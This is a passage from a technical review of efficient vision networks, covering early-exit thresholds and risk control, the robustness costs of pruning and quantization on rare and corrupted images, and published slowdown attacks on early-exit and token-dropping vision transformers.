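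Suppose an early exit classifies 100 pictures of half-hidden cars and 100 of blurred signs, each with 70% confidence, and gets 70 of each right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on both groups. If the deeper layers would recognise all the cars but still only 70 of the signs, the network should process the cars further and stop at the exit for the signs. No confidence threshold can separate the two groups, because the exit's confidence is the same for both.

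Kubaty and colleagues train a small add-on network for each exit to predict whether stopping there is right. The network uses the five highest class probabilities and how the probabilities of those classes changed over the earlier exits. Stopping counts as right if the current answer is correct or if every later exit would also be wrong.

The table gives their results for ViT-Small on ImageNet, with the threshold set so that the network uses a given share of its full computation on average.

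| Version | Calibration error | Accuracy at 25% | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exits | 16% | 39.7% | 71.0% | 80.2% |
| Calibrated exits | 2% | 39.4% | 72.0% | 80.3% |
| Add-on network | 15% | 40.2% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

Calibration removed most of the calibration error and gained one point at half the computation, but it lost slightly at a quarter. The add-on network was better at all three settings although its scores were badly calibrated, but it beat the calibrated exits by less than a point. A test with MSDNet on CIFAR-100 supports the argument more strongly. The researchers deliberately made the calibrated exits overconfident, and the network's trade-off between computation and accuracy improved.

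The add-on network is designed to save computation, and using it for safety would be a mistake. It gives a high score both to images that the exit gets right and to images that every exit will get wrong, because further computation would be wasted on either. If the braking system treated the score as confidence, it would rely most on some images that the main model gets wrong. A pedestrian whom the main model can't recognise at any depth may still show up on radar, so the rest of the car needs a separate signal that the answer is doubtful.

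### Thresholds with a limit on the error

Risk control is meant to limit how many mistakes early exits cause. The engineer picks a tolerable error rate ε, runs the trained network on held-out images, and chooses the lowest exit threshold that keeps the error within ε, with a small correction for chance. The network doesn't need retraining.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied this to image classification. Their method gives each image a loss of 1 if the early answer is wrong and the full network's answer is right, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. The −1 is there because later layers sometimes spoil an answer that an earlier one had right. With R(λ) as the average loss on n held-out images, they choose the lowest λ for which

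(n R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 stands for the next, unseen image, which the formula counts as an error before averaging over all n + 1 images. With 100 held-out images and ε = 5%, the early exits may cause at most four net errors, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5% and (5 + 1)/101 is above it. With 1,000 images, the limit is 49, so the correction soon becomes negligible.

This version keeps the error below ε on average over possible sets of held-out images, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the error below ε for at least 90% of such sets. On ImageNet, with only 100 held-out images and ε = 5%, four early-exit networks ran 61% fewer layers on average with the first version and 46% fewer with the stricter one.

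The savings from early exits shrink quickly as the limit on lost quality tightens. Jazbec and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes. Under the stricter version, limiting the loss in label quality to 5 points saved about 35% of the layers, and limiting it to 1 point saved no more than 10%. Limiting the loss in the quality of the probabilities to 1% allowed no early exits.

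The limit applies to the extra errors that early exit causes. If the full network is wrong on 20% of images, a limit of 5 percentage points allows the faster one to be wrong on 25%. The limit is also an average over all images, so the faster network can meet it even if it no longer recognizes a rare class. For footage without labels, the method can treat the full network's answers as correct and limit the share of predictions that early exit changes.

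*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, February 2026) instead limits the share of wrong answers among the images that leave at each exit. It combines this limit with distillation from a slowly updated average of the network itself. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a target of 5%.

| Rule | Error among early answers | Average depth used | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 90% | 6.8% | 72% | 81.5% |
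| Entropy below 0.5 | 7.5% | 65% | 80.9% |
| Controlled thresholds | 4.8% | 59% | 82.3% |

A threshold of 90% confidence does not guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, and an entropy threshold of 0.5 has no obvious equivalent in errors. Controlled thresholds let the engineer set the target error rate directly. They account for only part of the improvement in the last row, because that row's network also had extra distillation, while the first two rows come from a baseline network. Without distillation, the network needed 88% of its depth for the same target. Khazem's tests used small image sets, and the results on early exits are mostly for ResNet-50. For the two ViTs in the study, the paper gives only the accuracy of the last exit.

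The guarantee also doesn't match how the network runs. Khazem sets each exit's threshold on all the held-out images, but in use the second exit receives only those that the first one passed on. Suppose the second exit would accept 800 images out of 1,000 and get 40 of them wrong, or 5%. If 500 of the 800 have already left at the first exit, they were probably the easy ones, and the second exit might have got only 5 of them wrong. It would then get 35 of the remaining 300 wrong, or about 12%. Jazbec and colleagues avoid this problem by testing one shared threshold on the output of the whole network.

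### What happens to the guarantee in fog

Both methods assume that the held-out images and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined images is equally probable, so the formula can treat the next image as one more member of the held-out set. If the held-out images come from dry summer days and the next one from a snowstorm, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A threshold that let through 4% errors in summer may let through 15% in snow, and neither method gives a warning. A less obvious problem is that ten thousand frames from a single drive may show only a few dozen different scenes, so they provide less evidence about the next drive than ten thousand independent images would.

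Khazem acknowledges this limit, as do Jazbec and colleagues. Khazem replies that corrupted images tend to make the early exits less confident, so the network passes them on to deeper, more robust layers. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the last exit did have a much lower corruption error than the first (20.9 against 30.2), so going deeper would help. But Khazem's paper doesn't report how many corrupted images went deeper, or how often the early answers were wrong.

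Bajpai and Hanawal found a case where the reply fails. They added noise to photographs and had a large model caption them using several early-exit methods. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Method | Speed-up, light noise | Speed-up, heavy noise | Score, light noise | Score, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 142.5 | 128.6 |
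| JEI-DNN (learned exit rule) | 1.58 | 1.74 | 128.9 | 93.9 |
| BEEM (combines several exits) | 1.60 | 1.82 | 132.0 | 104.5 |
| Risk control | 1.47 | 1.68 | 134.3 | 116.9 |
| UAT (adaptive threshold) | 1.70 | 1.81 | 139.7 | 125.5 |

As image noise increased, every method stopped earlier, so damaged images don't always go through more layers. The full model lost 10% of its score, JEI-DNN lost 27% and BEEM 21%. Risk control did better but still lost 13%, because its threshold was set on clean images. These results are for captioning, where a model can go wrong in more ways than in classification, so the numbers won't carry over to a road-sign classifier.

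UAT, Bajpai and Hanawal's own method, lost only about as much as the full model. It keeps ten candidate thresholds and learns during use, without labels, which one best balances speed and estimated correctness. A small network trained in advance makes that estimate. If fog also makes this network's estimates wrong, UAT may move the threshold in the wrong direction.

Passing hard images on to deeper layers therefore protects the network only if the damage to the image lowers the early exits' confidence and the deeper layers can still recognise the object. A deadline rule like UniExit's may also stop processing before the image reaches those layers. When the protection works, it takes extra time. In the example with three exits, fog raised the average time from 21.9 to 29.4 milliseconds, so the network would use the most power and miss the most deadlines in fog, when the car most needs an answer.

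## What do pruned and low-precision models lose on rare and unfamiliar images?

Pruning and quantization change a model's weights, so they affect how it processes every image, whereas early exit keeps the weights and skips layers for only some images. Pruning or quantizing a model can leave its accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged while clearly reducing it on noisy or unusual ones. Quantizing to eight bits usually lowers accuracy very little. Removing 90% of the weights or quantizing activations to four bits can lower it a lot, though the loss varies widely with the exact method.

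### Removing weights, heads or layers

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. For example, pruning half of the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 would leave 0.8 and 0.3. Gradual magnitude pruning does this in steps during training, and a removed weight can return if further training makes it large again.

Scattered zeros seldom make a chip faster, because chips multiply in regular blocks. To skip the zeros, a program has to look up the positions of the remaining weights, which often takes longer than multiplying by zero. Some recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros, but only in a fixed pattern of two zeros in every four weights. Pruning also saves less memory than the share of removed weights suggests, because the positions of the remaining weights have to be stored too. One 384 × 384 matrix of DeiT-Small takes 295 kB at 16 bits per weight. With 90% of the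 weights removed, the rest take 29 kB and the map of their positions takes 18 kB at one bit per position, so the matrix shrinks by a factor of six instead of ten.

Removing a whole head or layer leaves ordinary, smaller matrices that any chip can multiply quickly. Each of DeiT-Small's six heads accounts for 4 × 384 × 64 = 98,304 weights, or 5.6% of a layer. Saha and Xu describe UVC, a method that halved the number of operations in the smaller DeiT-Tiny by removing heads and narrowing layers, with little loss of accuracy.

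Whole layers can be removed because each one only adds to the tokens it receives. If a layer adds little, its output points in nearly the same direction as its input, and the network can work without it. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, used this similarity to choose which layers to remove from several ViTs. They removed 20% of DINOv2-Giant's layers without retraining. The network then processed 1.24 times as many images per second, close to the 1.25 times expected from the layer count, and lost less than 1% of its ImageNet accuracy.

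However, DINOv2-Giant has 40 layers and over a billion weights, and the study found more redundancy in deep networks. A 12-layer model that fits on a drone has less redundancy to remove. Viespoli and Nanni also tested on 12 other datasets with a newly trained final classifier, and moderate pruning kept DINOv2 within 2 percentage points of its original accuracy. Two of these datasets involve a real shift, one to satellite images of other regions and one to plankton photographed with another instrument. But the 2-point result is for the whole collection, so the loss on either of these two could be larger.

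### Rounding numbers to a grid

Quantization replaces each number x with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(x) = s · (clip(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1) − z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring points, b is the number of bits, and the zero point z shifts the grid so it can cover negative numbers. Rounding causes an error of at most s/2. Clipping moves any number beyond either end of the grid to the nearest endpoint, which can cause a much larger error.

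Suppose most activations in a layer (the numbers the network computes from the image) lie between −0.8 and 0.7, but one is 12. Four bits give 16 grid points. A scale of 0.1 represents the ordinary values well but clips the outlier to 0.7, while a scale of 0.853 reaches the outlier but rounds everything between −0.43 and 0.43 to zero. With eight bits, which give 256 points, a scale of 0.05 represents both well.

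| Original value | 4 bits, s = 0.1 | 4 bits, s = 0.853 | 8 bits, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 11.95 | 12.00 |

Over the same range, a four-bit grid has steps 17 times as wide as an eight-bit grid, since 255/15 = 17.

Post-training quantization sets the scales for a finished network by running a small set of images, called the calibration set, through it. Quantization-aware training keeps training the network with the rounding in place. It often gives better results, but it needs training data and far more computation.

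### Why four bits are hard for a ViT

Weights cause less trouble than activations because they never change, and each column of a weight matrix can have its own scale. If X and W are the whole numbers that stand for activations and weights, one output of a layer is

yⱼ = Σ꜀ x꜀ w꜀ⱼ ≈ s tⱼ Σ꜀ X꜀ W꜀ⱼ,

leaving out the zero points. The chip adds up products of small whole numbers and multiplies by the scales s and tⱼ once at the end. If every activation channel c had its own scale, that scale would have to stay inside the sum and the fast whole-number arithmetic would no longer work. Most systems therefore use one scale for all the activations that enter a layer, so one large channel can spoil the resolution of the rest.

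Several parts of a ViT produce unevenly spread activations. One is attention, whose weights average about 0.005 in DeiT-Small because it has 197 tokens. A four-bit grid with even steps from 0 to 1 rounds every weight below 0.033 to zero, so a token that attends evenly to the whole image would receive nothing. Another is the feed-forward network's activation function, which never returns less than −0.17 but can return large positive values.

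Special grids reduce these problems. PTQ4ViT uses two scales for each of these two kinds of activation, and AdaLog spaces its points logarithmically, close together near zero and farther apart for large values.

Some ViTs also develop a few tokens with very large values, often in unimportant areas such as plain background. Earlier research found that these outlier tokens carry information about the whole image and that long training on large datasets makes them more likely. Clipping them to fit a low-precision format may therefore lose some of that information, while widening the format's range to include them means rounding the values of other patches more coarsely.

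### Thirty trainings per setting

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) is the best-known study of what compression does to individual classes and images. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times for each setting, with different random starts. For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then used a t-test to check whether this difference changed between the original and compressed networks. They also flagged every image for which the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 originals.

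| Setting | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed-point arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

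Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by four points, but it changed the relative accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes. Compared with the average, more of these classes improved than declined, but the declines were larger on average. All three kinds of quantization affected far fewer classes than heavy pruning did.

Pruning also did more damage on corrupted images. In the paper's appendix, accuracy under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, fell from 42.2% to 25.3% with 90% of the weights removed, a relative loss of 40%. (The main text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but the appendix shows a fall of 30% there, from 43.8% to 30.8%.) Averaging the appendix's results shows how much the loss depends on the corruption:

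| Weights removed | Ordinary images | Three kinds of noise | Nine other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 43.8% | 52.9% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 39.9% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 29.7% | 47.8% |

With 90% of its weights removed, the network lost 14 points on noisy images, 5 on images with other kinds of corruption (such as blur, fog or JPEG compression), and 4 on ordinary images. Heavy pruning is therefore a particular worry for a camera that works in the dark, where sensor noise is strong.

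On ImageNet-A, accuracy fell by 60% in relative terms, but only from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 to 27 of its 7,500 images. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of what a model loses when it is shrunk.

Hooker and colleagues compared the pruned networks only with the large original. They didn't test a smaller network that needs as much memory or time as a pruned one, so an engineer can't tell from their results whether pruning was a bad choice.

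### How much of the count is chance?

The 16-bit row is a useful check because converting a 32-bit network to 16 bits changes almost every weight by less than 0.05%, so the two should agree on nearly every image. Yet the audit flagged 2,019 images for this setting, more than for the networks with 30% of their weights removed.

This is probably because each setting had its own 30 training runs. Suppose an image shows a desk with a computer and a monitor, and about half of all trained networks label it "computer" and half "monitor". One group of 30 may split 16 to 14 and the next 14 to 16, so the image is flagged even though compression had no effect on it. About 2,000 flagged images, or 4% of the test set, may therefore reflect normal variation between two groups of training runs. The counts for eight-bit numbers and for 50% pruning are hardly higher. At 90% pruning, 5,136 images are flagged,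 about 3,100 above that level.

The audit doesn't report a comparison between two groups of uncompressed networks, which would have settled the question. Researchers call disagreement between retrained models "churn". *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) avoids churn by compressing one fixed model and comparing the result with the original.

Chance also affects the class counts. A change counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 classes, that would give about 50 false alarms, and the 16-bit networks had 58 classes with significant changes. The 637 classes at 90% pruning are far more than chance would produce. But averaging over 30 networks makes even small changes detectable, so a significant change in a class's recall may be small.

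The flagged images were also unusual in themselves. Hooker and colleagues showed 85 people 1,230 images without telling them which half had been flagged.

| Property of the image | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or impossible to confirm | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Class very similar to others | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Painting, cartoon or sculpture | 5.8% | 3.4% |
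| Corrupted image | 13.7% | 14.4% |

When a compressed model changes its answer on a mislabelled image, it has not necessarily become worse. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum et al., 2021) separates difficult training images into atypical ones, which a network can learn with more examples, and noisy ones, whose labels are wrong. A network gives low probability to the labels of both, so an auditor can't use its confidence to tell them apart. The atypical images matter much more for safety, because they show rare things that do happen, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a motorway, and a network that stops recognising them has become worse. An auditor therefore has to check the labels of the images on which the answer changed before counting those changes as damage.

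### The method of pruning matters

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the loss of robustness came from the pruning method, and that compression need not cause it. They trained five CNNs of different sizes on CIFAR-10, pruned them in six ways, removing 50 to 95% of the weights, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C.

Two of the methods were traditional. One prunes a trained network and then trains it a little longer, and the other is the gradual magnitude pruning that Hooker and colleagues had used. Both made the networks less robust than the originals, especially after heavy pruning.

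The other four methods build on the "lottery ticket" idea, that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can perform as well as the whole. Two train the network fully, prune it, and then repeat the training. One restarts from the weights' early values, and the other keeps the trained weights and restarts only the schedule that controls the size of the training steps. Both produced networks that matched or slightly exceeded the original on ordinary and corrupted images. The last two methods never train the weights. They start with a large network with random weights and learn which weights to remove, and one also reduces each remaining weight to a single bit. These networks gained the most on corrupted images, though some were slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

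Diffenderfer and colleagues then added wave patterns of many frequencies to the test images. The traditionally pruned networks had error rates up to 10 percentage points higher than the original's on some patterns, while the networks with untrained weights had error rates up to 50 points lower on some. So the gains extended beyond the 15 standard corruptions.

This is good evidence that pruning doesn't have to reduce robustness, but it doesn't refute the audit. CIFAR-10 is a much easier task, and Hooker and colleagues found that pruning significantly affected at most two of its ten classes. The experiments measured average accuracy on corrupted images, not whether individual classes got worse. The largest gains also required a network that was oversized to begin with, and the methods remove scattered single weights, which would give little speedup on most chips.

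### Classes with few examples

ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images for each class, so the audit shows little about classes that are rare in the training data. Medical images are a better test, because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) pruned CNNs for medical images with several methods. Whichever method was used, accuracy generally fell earlier and further on rare diseases than on common ones. The paper suggests that the network learns several redundant ways to recognise a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so removing weights is more likely to destroy its ability to recognise the rare one.

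The pruning method may matter here too. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks on connected devices and found that pruning harmed some classes more than others, mostly because each layer was pruned separately. This removed too much of the small first layer, and changing the method avoided most of the harm. Some unevenness remained, consistent with earlier work the paper cites, including a proof that pruning distorts recall even when all classes are equally common.

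Quantization can have a similar effect. *CropCop* (2026) compressed a model that recognises 120 plant conditions, and its accuracy fell only from 98.51% to 98.46%. But the average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, fell by 2.6 points for classes with fewer than 100 training images. Several classes had only 7 to 30 test images, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

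### Vision transformers at four bits

The audit, the reply and the study of rare diseases all used CNNs, and there is less evidence on pruned ViTs. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) pruned both kinds of network and compared their answers with people's on 17 sets of distorted images. Pruning changed smaller models less than larger ones. A ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches got worse at finding objects without labels only after pruning removed more than 95% of its weights. The study used one pruning technique and two ViTs, and its overall scores can miss harm to single classes.

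Researchers have studied quantized ViTs more closely. In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (February 2026), Kuang and Wong compared small ViTs that had the same architecture as DeiT-Small but were trained differently. Two of the models in the table were trained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21K) before ImageNet, and two were trained on ImageNet alone. W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

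| Model and training images | 32 bits | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A8 | W8A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k first | 82.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 74.8% | 74.1% | 66.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k first | 81.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 79.8% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 67.9% |

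Reducing precision to eight bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and reducing it to six bits lowered accuracy by about one point. At four bits, accuracy fell by 12 to 17 points. DeiT, the least accurate network at full precision, was the most accurate at four bits. Kuang and Wong suggest that the strong data augmentation used to train DeiT made it less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

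Even at eight bits, the first DeiT3's negative log-likelihood rose from 0.733 to 0.819, although its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The model must have given less probability to the correct class on many images without changing its top answer. The other three networks hardly changed at eight bits.

Kuang and Wong then tested OOD detection, scoring each image by its highest class probability. The table gives AUPR in percentage points, averaged over the test sets.

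| Network | Loss at 4 bits, ImageNet only | Loss at 4 bits, ImageNet-22k first | Effect of ImageNet-22k at 32 bits | Effect at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 9.5 | 15.0 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| DeiT3 | 12.0 | 19.2 | −3.3 | −10.5 |

In both pairs, the network with more training data lost more. Kuang and Wong conclude that large-scale pretraining may make a network less robust to low precision. But of the two four-bit ViTs, which need the same computation, the one with more training data was still the slightly better detector. Of the two DeiT3s, the one trained only on ImageNet was better at both precisions.

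The cause is uncertain because the two DeiT3s also differ in augmentation and length of training, and the two ViTs in length of training. Attention heat maps didn't clarify it either. In Kuang and Wong's example, attention at four bits stayed stable in the DeiT3 that lost most of its ability to detect unknown objects, but shifted across the picture in the one that lost less. This agrees with Ponnock's finding that attention is a poor guide to robustness.

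The study tested only small models, with one quantization method, RepQ-ViT, and one way of detecting unknown objects. The four-bit models lose so much accuracy that a careful engineer would reject them anyway. With this method, a smaller network at eight bits is better than a larger one at four. DeiT-Tiny gets 72.2% of ImageNet right at full precision (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, *Recti-Q*, 2026), and at eight bits it should lose very little accuracy and take up about 6 MB. The four-bit DeiT-Small takes up 11 MB and gets only 67.9% right.

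### Four bits on corrupted images

A better quantization method gives a different result at four bits. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) quantized the larger ViT-Base to eight and six bits with PTQ4ViT and to four and three bits with AdaLog. They measured accuracy on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet images and on the same images with the 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity.

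| Bits for weights and activations | Ordinary | Corrupted | Loss, ordinary | Loss, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.3% | 55.6% | – | – |
| 8 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 47.3% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 28.4% | 7.5 | 27.2 |

At four bits, the network lost 1.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images, which many engineers would accept, but six times as much on corrupted ones. Renditions and sketches were affected less than corrupted images. Going from eight to four bits lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on ImageNet-R and 6.4 on ImageNet-Sketch.

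The gap between the six-bit and four-bit rows looks oddly large because they use different quantization methods. AdaLog at six bits reached 54.8% accuracy on corrupted images, almost as high as at full precision, while PTQ4ViT at four bits reached 18.9%. The choice of method at a given precision can therefore matter more than two extra bits.

Lowering the precision of activations caused most of the loss. With four-bit weights and eight-bit activations, AdaLog lost no accuracy on ordinary images and reached 54.1% on corrupted ones, 1.5 points below full precision. This combination also suits most chips, because their fast whole-number arithmetic works with eight bits. Kuang and Wong's small networks lost 5 to 9 points on ordinary images with the same combination, so the result may depend on both the method and the size of the network.

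Cha, Kwon and Lee base their explanation on the margin, the difference between the scores of the two highest-scoring classes. Corruption reduced this margin by 46%, while the rounding error stayed about the same. Suppose a model scores truck 2.0 higher than bus on an ordinary picture of a truck, and rounding shifts the difference by 1.5 in favour of bus. The model still answers truck. If fog reduces the original lead by 46%, to about 1.1, the same shift changes the answer to bus.

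Corruption also moves the activations to parts of the grid that the calibration images seldom used. In a fifth of the channels, the values bunched together enough to lose at least half a bit of resolution. Cha, Kwon and Lee shifted and stretched the activations of the last four layers and the final class token back towards their usual range. This raised the four-bit network's accuracy on corrupted images from 47.3% to 53.6%. It also raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 3.8 points, so only part of the gain came from repairing quantization damage.

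A three-bit ViT-Base is a poor choice even for its size. It takes about 32 MB and classifies 28.4% of the corrupted images correctly, while a six-bit ViT-Small takes about 17 MB and classifies 32.1% correctly.

Quantizing only the weights can also do harm that doesn't show up on ordinary images. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues quantized the weights of DeiT-Small with a method that uses no calibration images. The last column gives the average result for reduced contrast and three kinds of noise, all at the highest severity.

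| Bits per weight | Ordinary images | Four corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Reducing precision from 32 bits to three lowered accuracy by 6 points on ordinary images and 22 on corrupted ones. The paper presents these four corruptions as the worst cases, so the average loss over all 15 is probably smaller. The same method appeared to barely harm ResNet-50, but it shrank that network only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of the weights can't have been at four bits. The comparison therefore doesn't show that CNNs lose less accuracy than ViTs when quantized.

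### When lower precision helps

Quantization can improve some kinds of reliability while harming others. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 quantization methods on ten CLIP-style models in more than 700,000 evaluations. In some models, eight-bit precision improved calibration, OOD detection and accuracy on noisy images. But accuracy on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches tended to fall, and the models relied more on misleading cues such as an animal's usual background.

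Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both effects to rounding, which obscures the finest details in the network's features and leaves them coarser. Coarse features remain reliable under noise, but the network may need fine detail to recognise an object in an unusual setting.

The results are less favorable than the title suggests. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of the eight-bit evaluations, mainly those that used quantization-aware training. Post-training quantization usually made it worse. The quantized models had an average ECE of 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals, but only after the researchers adjusted a number that controls overall confidence, which they didn't do for the originals. The tests on noisy images used the small pictures of CIFAR-10-C at medium severity.

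These results also complicate Kuang and Wong's conclusion about pretraining. Models trained on carefully filtered web images tolerated quantization well, and some did better than larger models trained on unfiltered images, so the quality of the data may matter more than the amount.

For a robot, these errors matter if they make it fail at its task. *LoopQ* (2026) tested quantized models that turn images and instructions into movements, on simulated tasks with changes in lighting, camera position, wording and other conditions. These changes caused more failures than quantization did, lowering one full-precision model's success rate by 40 percentage points or more. Eight-bit weights added almost no failures in the two models for which the paper gives a figure. For two other models, general-purpose four-bit methods made a statistically significant difference in only 3 of 56 comparisons, about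 as many as chance would produce. But QuantVLA, a method designed for robot models, lowered the success rate by 10.8 percentage points when the camera position changed.

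## Can an attacker exploit the shortcuts?

If a network uses less computation on easy images, an attacker can try to alter those images so that the network processes them as hard ones. The answer may stay correct, but it takes more energy and may arrive late. In tests on ViTs that drop a varying number of tokens, such attacks raised the computation per image by 24 to 45%. The increase is limited because the attack can't make the network process more tokens than the image has. Dropping tokens can also make it easier to provoke a wrong answer, and the token count doesn't limit the harm from that.

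### What the attacker needs

An attacker can change the image on its way from the camera to the network, put a printed patch in the camera's view, or tamper with the training data or the weights. Changing the image allows the finest control, but it requires a break-in, and an attacker who has broken in could also blank the picture. A slowdown is harder to notice than a blank picture. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may miss an attack that leaves them correct.

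In most experiments, the attacker knows the network's weights and its rule for saving computation. That is the worst case for the defender, but it is plausible for a product that runs a published model unchanged.

### Early exits that never open

Most attacks that cause wrong answers don't slow down a network with early exits, and they often make it stop sooner because the early exits assign high confidence to a wrong class. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed this on CNNs in *A Panda?* and then built DeepSloth, an attack that keeps confidence low at every early exit, so almost every image goes through the whole network.

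A network's use of its exits can be scored from 0, when no image leaves early, to nearly 1, when almost all leave at the start. The DeepSloth attack lowered this score by 90 to 100%. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy fell from 88% to 13%, so the basic attack causes errors as well as delay. A variant designed to preserve the answers kept accuracy at 81% and still lowered the score to 0.02.

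The paper also reports that DeepSloth "amplifies the latency by 1.5-5×" when a small device runs the first part of a network and a server runs the rest. That range is the ratio of the added delay to the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. The attack raised the average time per image from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, a factor of 22, and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on a harder set of images, a factor of 1.5. The factors differ because the device normally sends only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images to the server but 67% of the harder ones. Even 11 milliseconds would be fast enough for a camera that takes 25 pictures a second.

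The attack was much weaker under more realistic conditions. A single change that the attacker prepares once and adds to every image lowered the score by only 3 to 21%. When the attacker didn't know the target network and prepared the images on another one, the effect depended on which two networks were involved. Images prepared on an MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's score from 0.77 to 0.63, but images prepared on the VGG-16 lowered the MSDNet's score only from 0.89 to 0.87.

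### Making a ViT keep its tokens

*Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on ViTs whose token count depends on the image. SlowFormer is a patch that the attacker prepares once and pastes onto every image. Gu and colleagues report that it can cover as little as 2% of the image, which is about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. DeSparsify makes slight changes to the whole image, and normally computes them separately for each image.

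Both attacks work against three methods of dropping tokens. ATS samples tokens according to the class token's attention. A-ViT stops processing a token once its score, added up over the layers, reaches a threshold. AdaViT adds small networks that switch off tokens, attention heads and parts of layers. All three methods' decisions change gradually with the pixels, so an attacker can alter the image to make the model keep more, just as other attacks alter an image to make a classifier choose a wrong class.

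The table shows how many bill
ions of operations networks the size of DeiT-Small need. They need 4.60 billion when they keep every token. In the last column, the network has a limit on the number of tokens.

| Token reduction | No attack | SlowFormer | DeSparsify | DeSparsify, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 3.95 |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.17 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 2.36 |

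The DeSparsify attack raises the number of operations by 24% for A-ViT, 35% for ATS and 45% for AdaViT. According to Goyal and colleagues' table, it cancels 43 to 100% of the savings. Gu and colleagues give nearly the same range, 44 to 100%, but describe it as the increase in operations.

A-ViT loses all of its savings and AdaViT less than half, but DeSparsify adds about a billion operations in all three cases. A-ViT had saved only 0.9 billion to begin with, and AdaViT under attack still uses fewer operations than A-ViT on ordinary images. These figures weaken the explanation repeated in the survey, that a more elaborate decision network is harder to manipulate than A-ViT's simple score.

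DeSparsify lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The SlowFormer patches in the comparison lowered it by more than 76 points, so they would be dangerous in a car mainly because the network could no longer recognise anything. An attacker can also design a SlowFormer patch to preserve the network's answers, but the survey reports no results for this version.

DeSparsify may threaten battery life more than processing speed. Goyal and colleagues cite increases of about 72% in energy and 37% in memory for one version, while the number of images processed per second changed by only about 8%. A drone under such an attack might still process images as fast as its camera takes them but have to land early.

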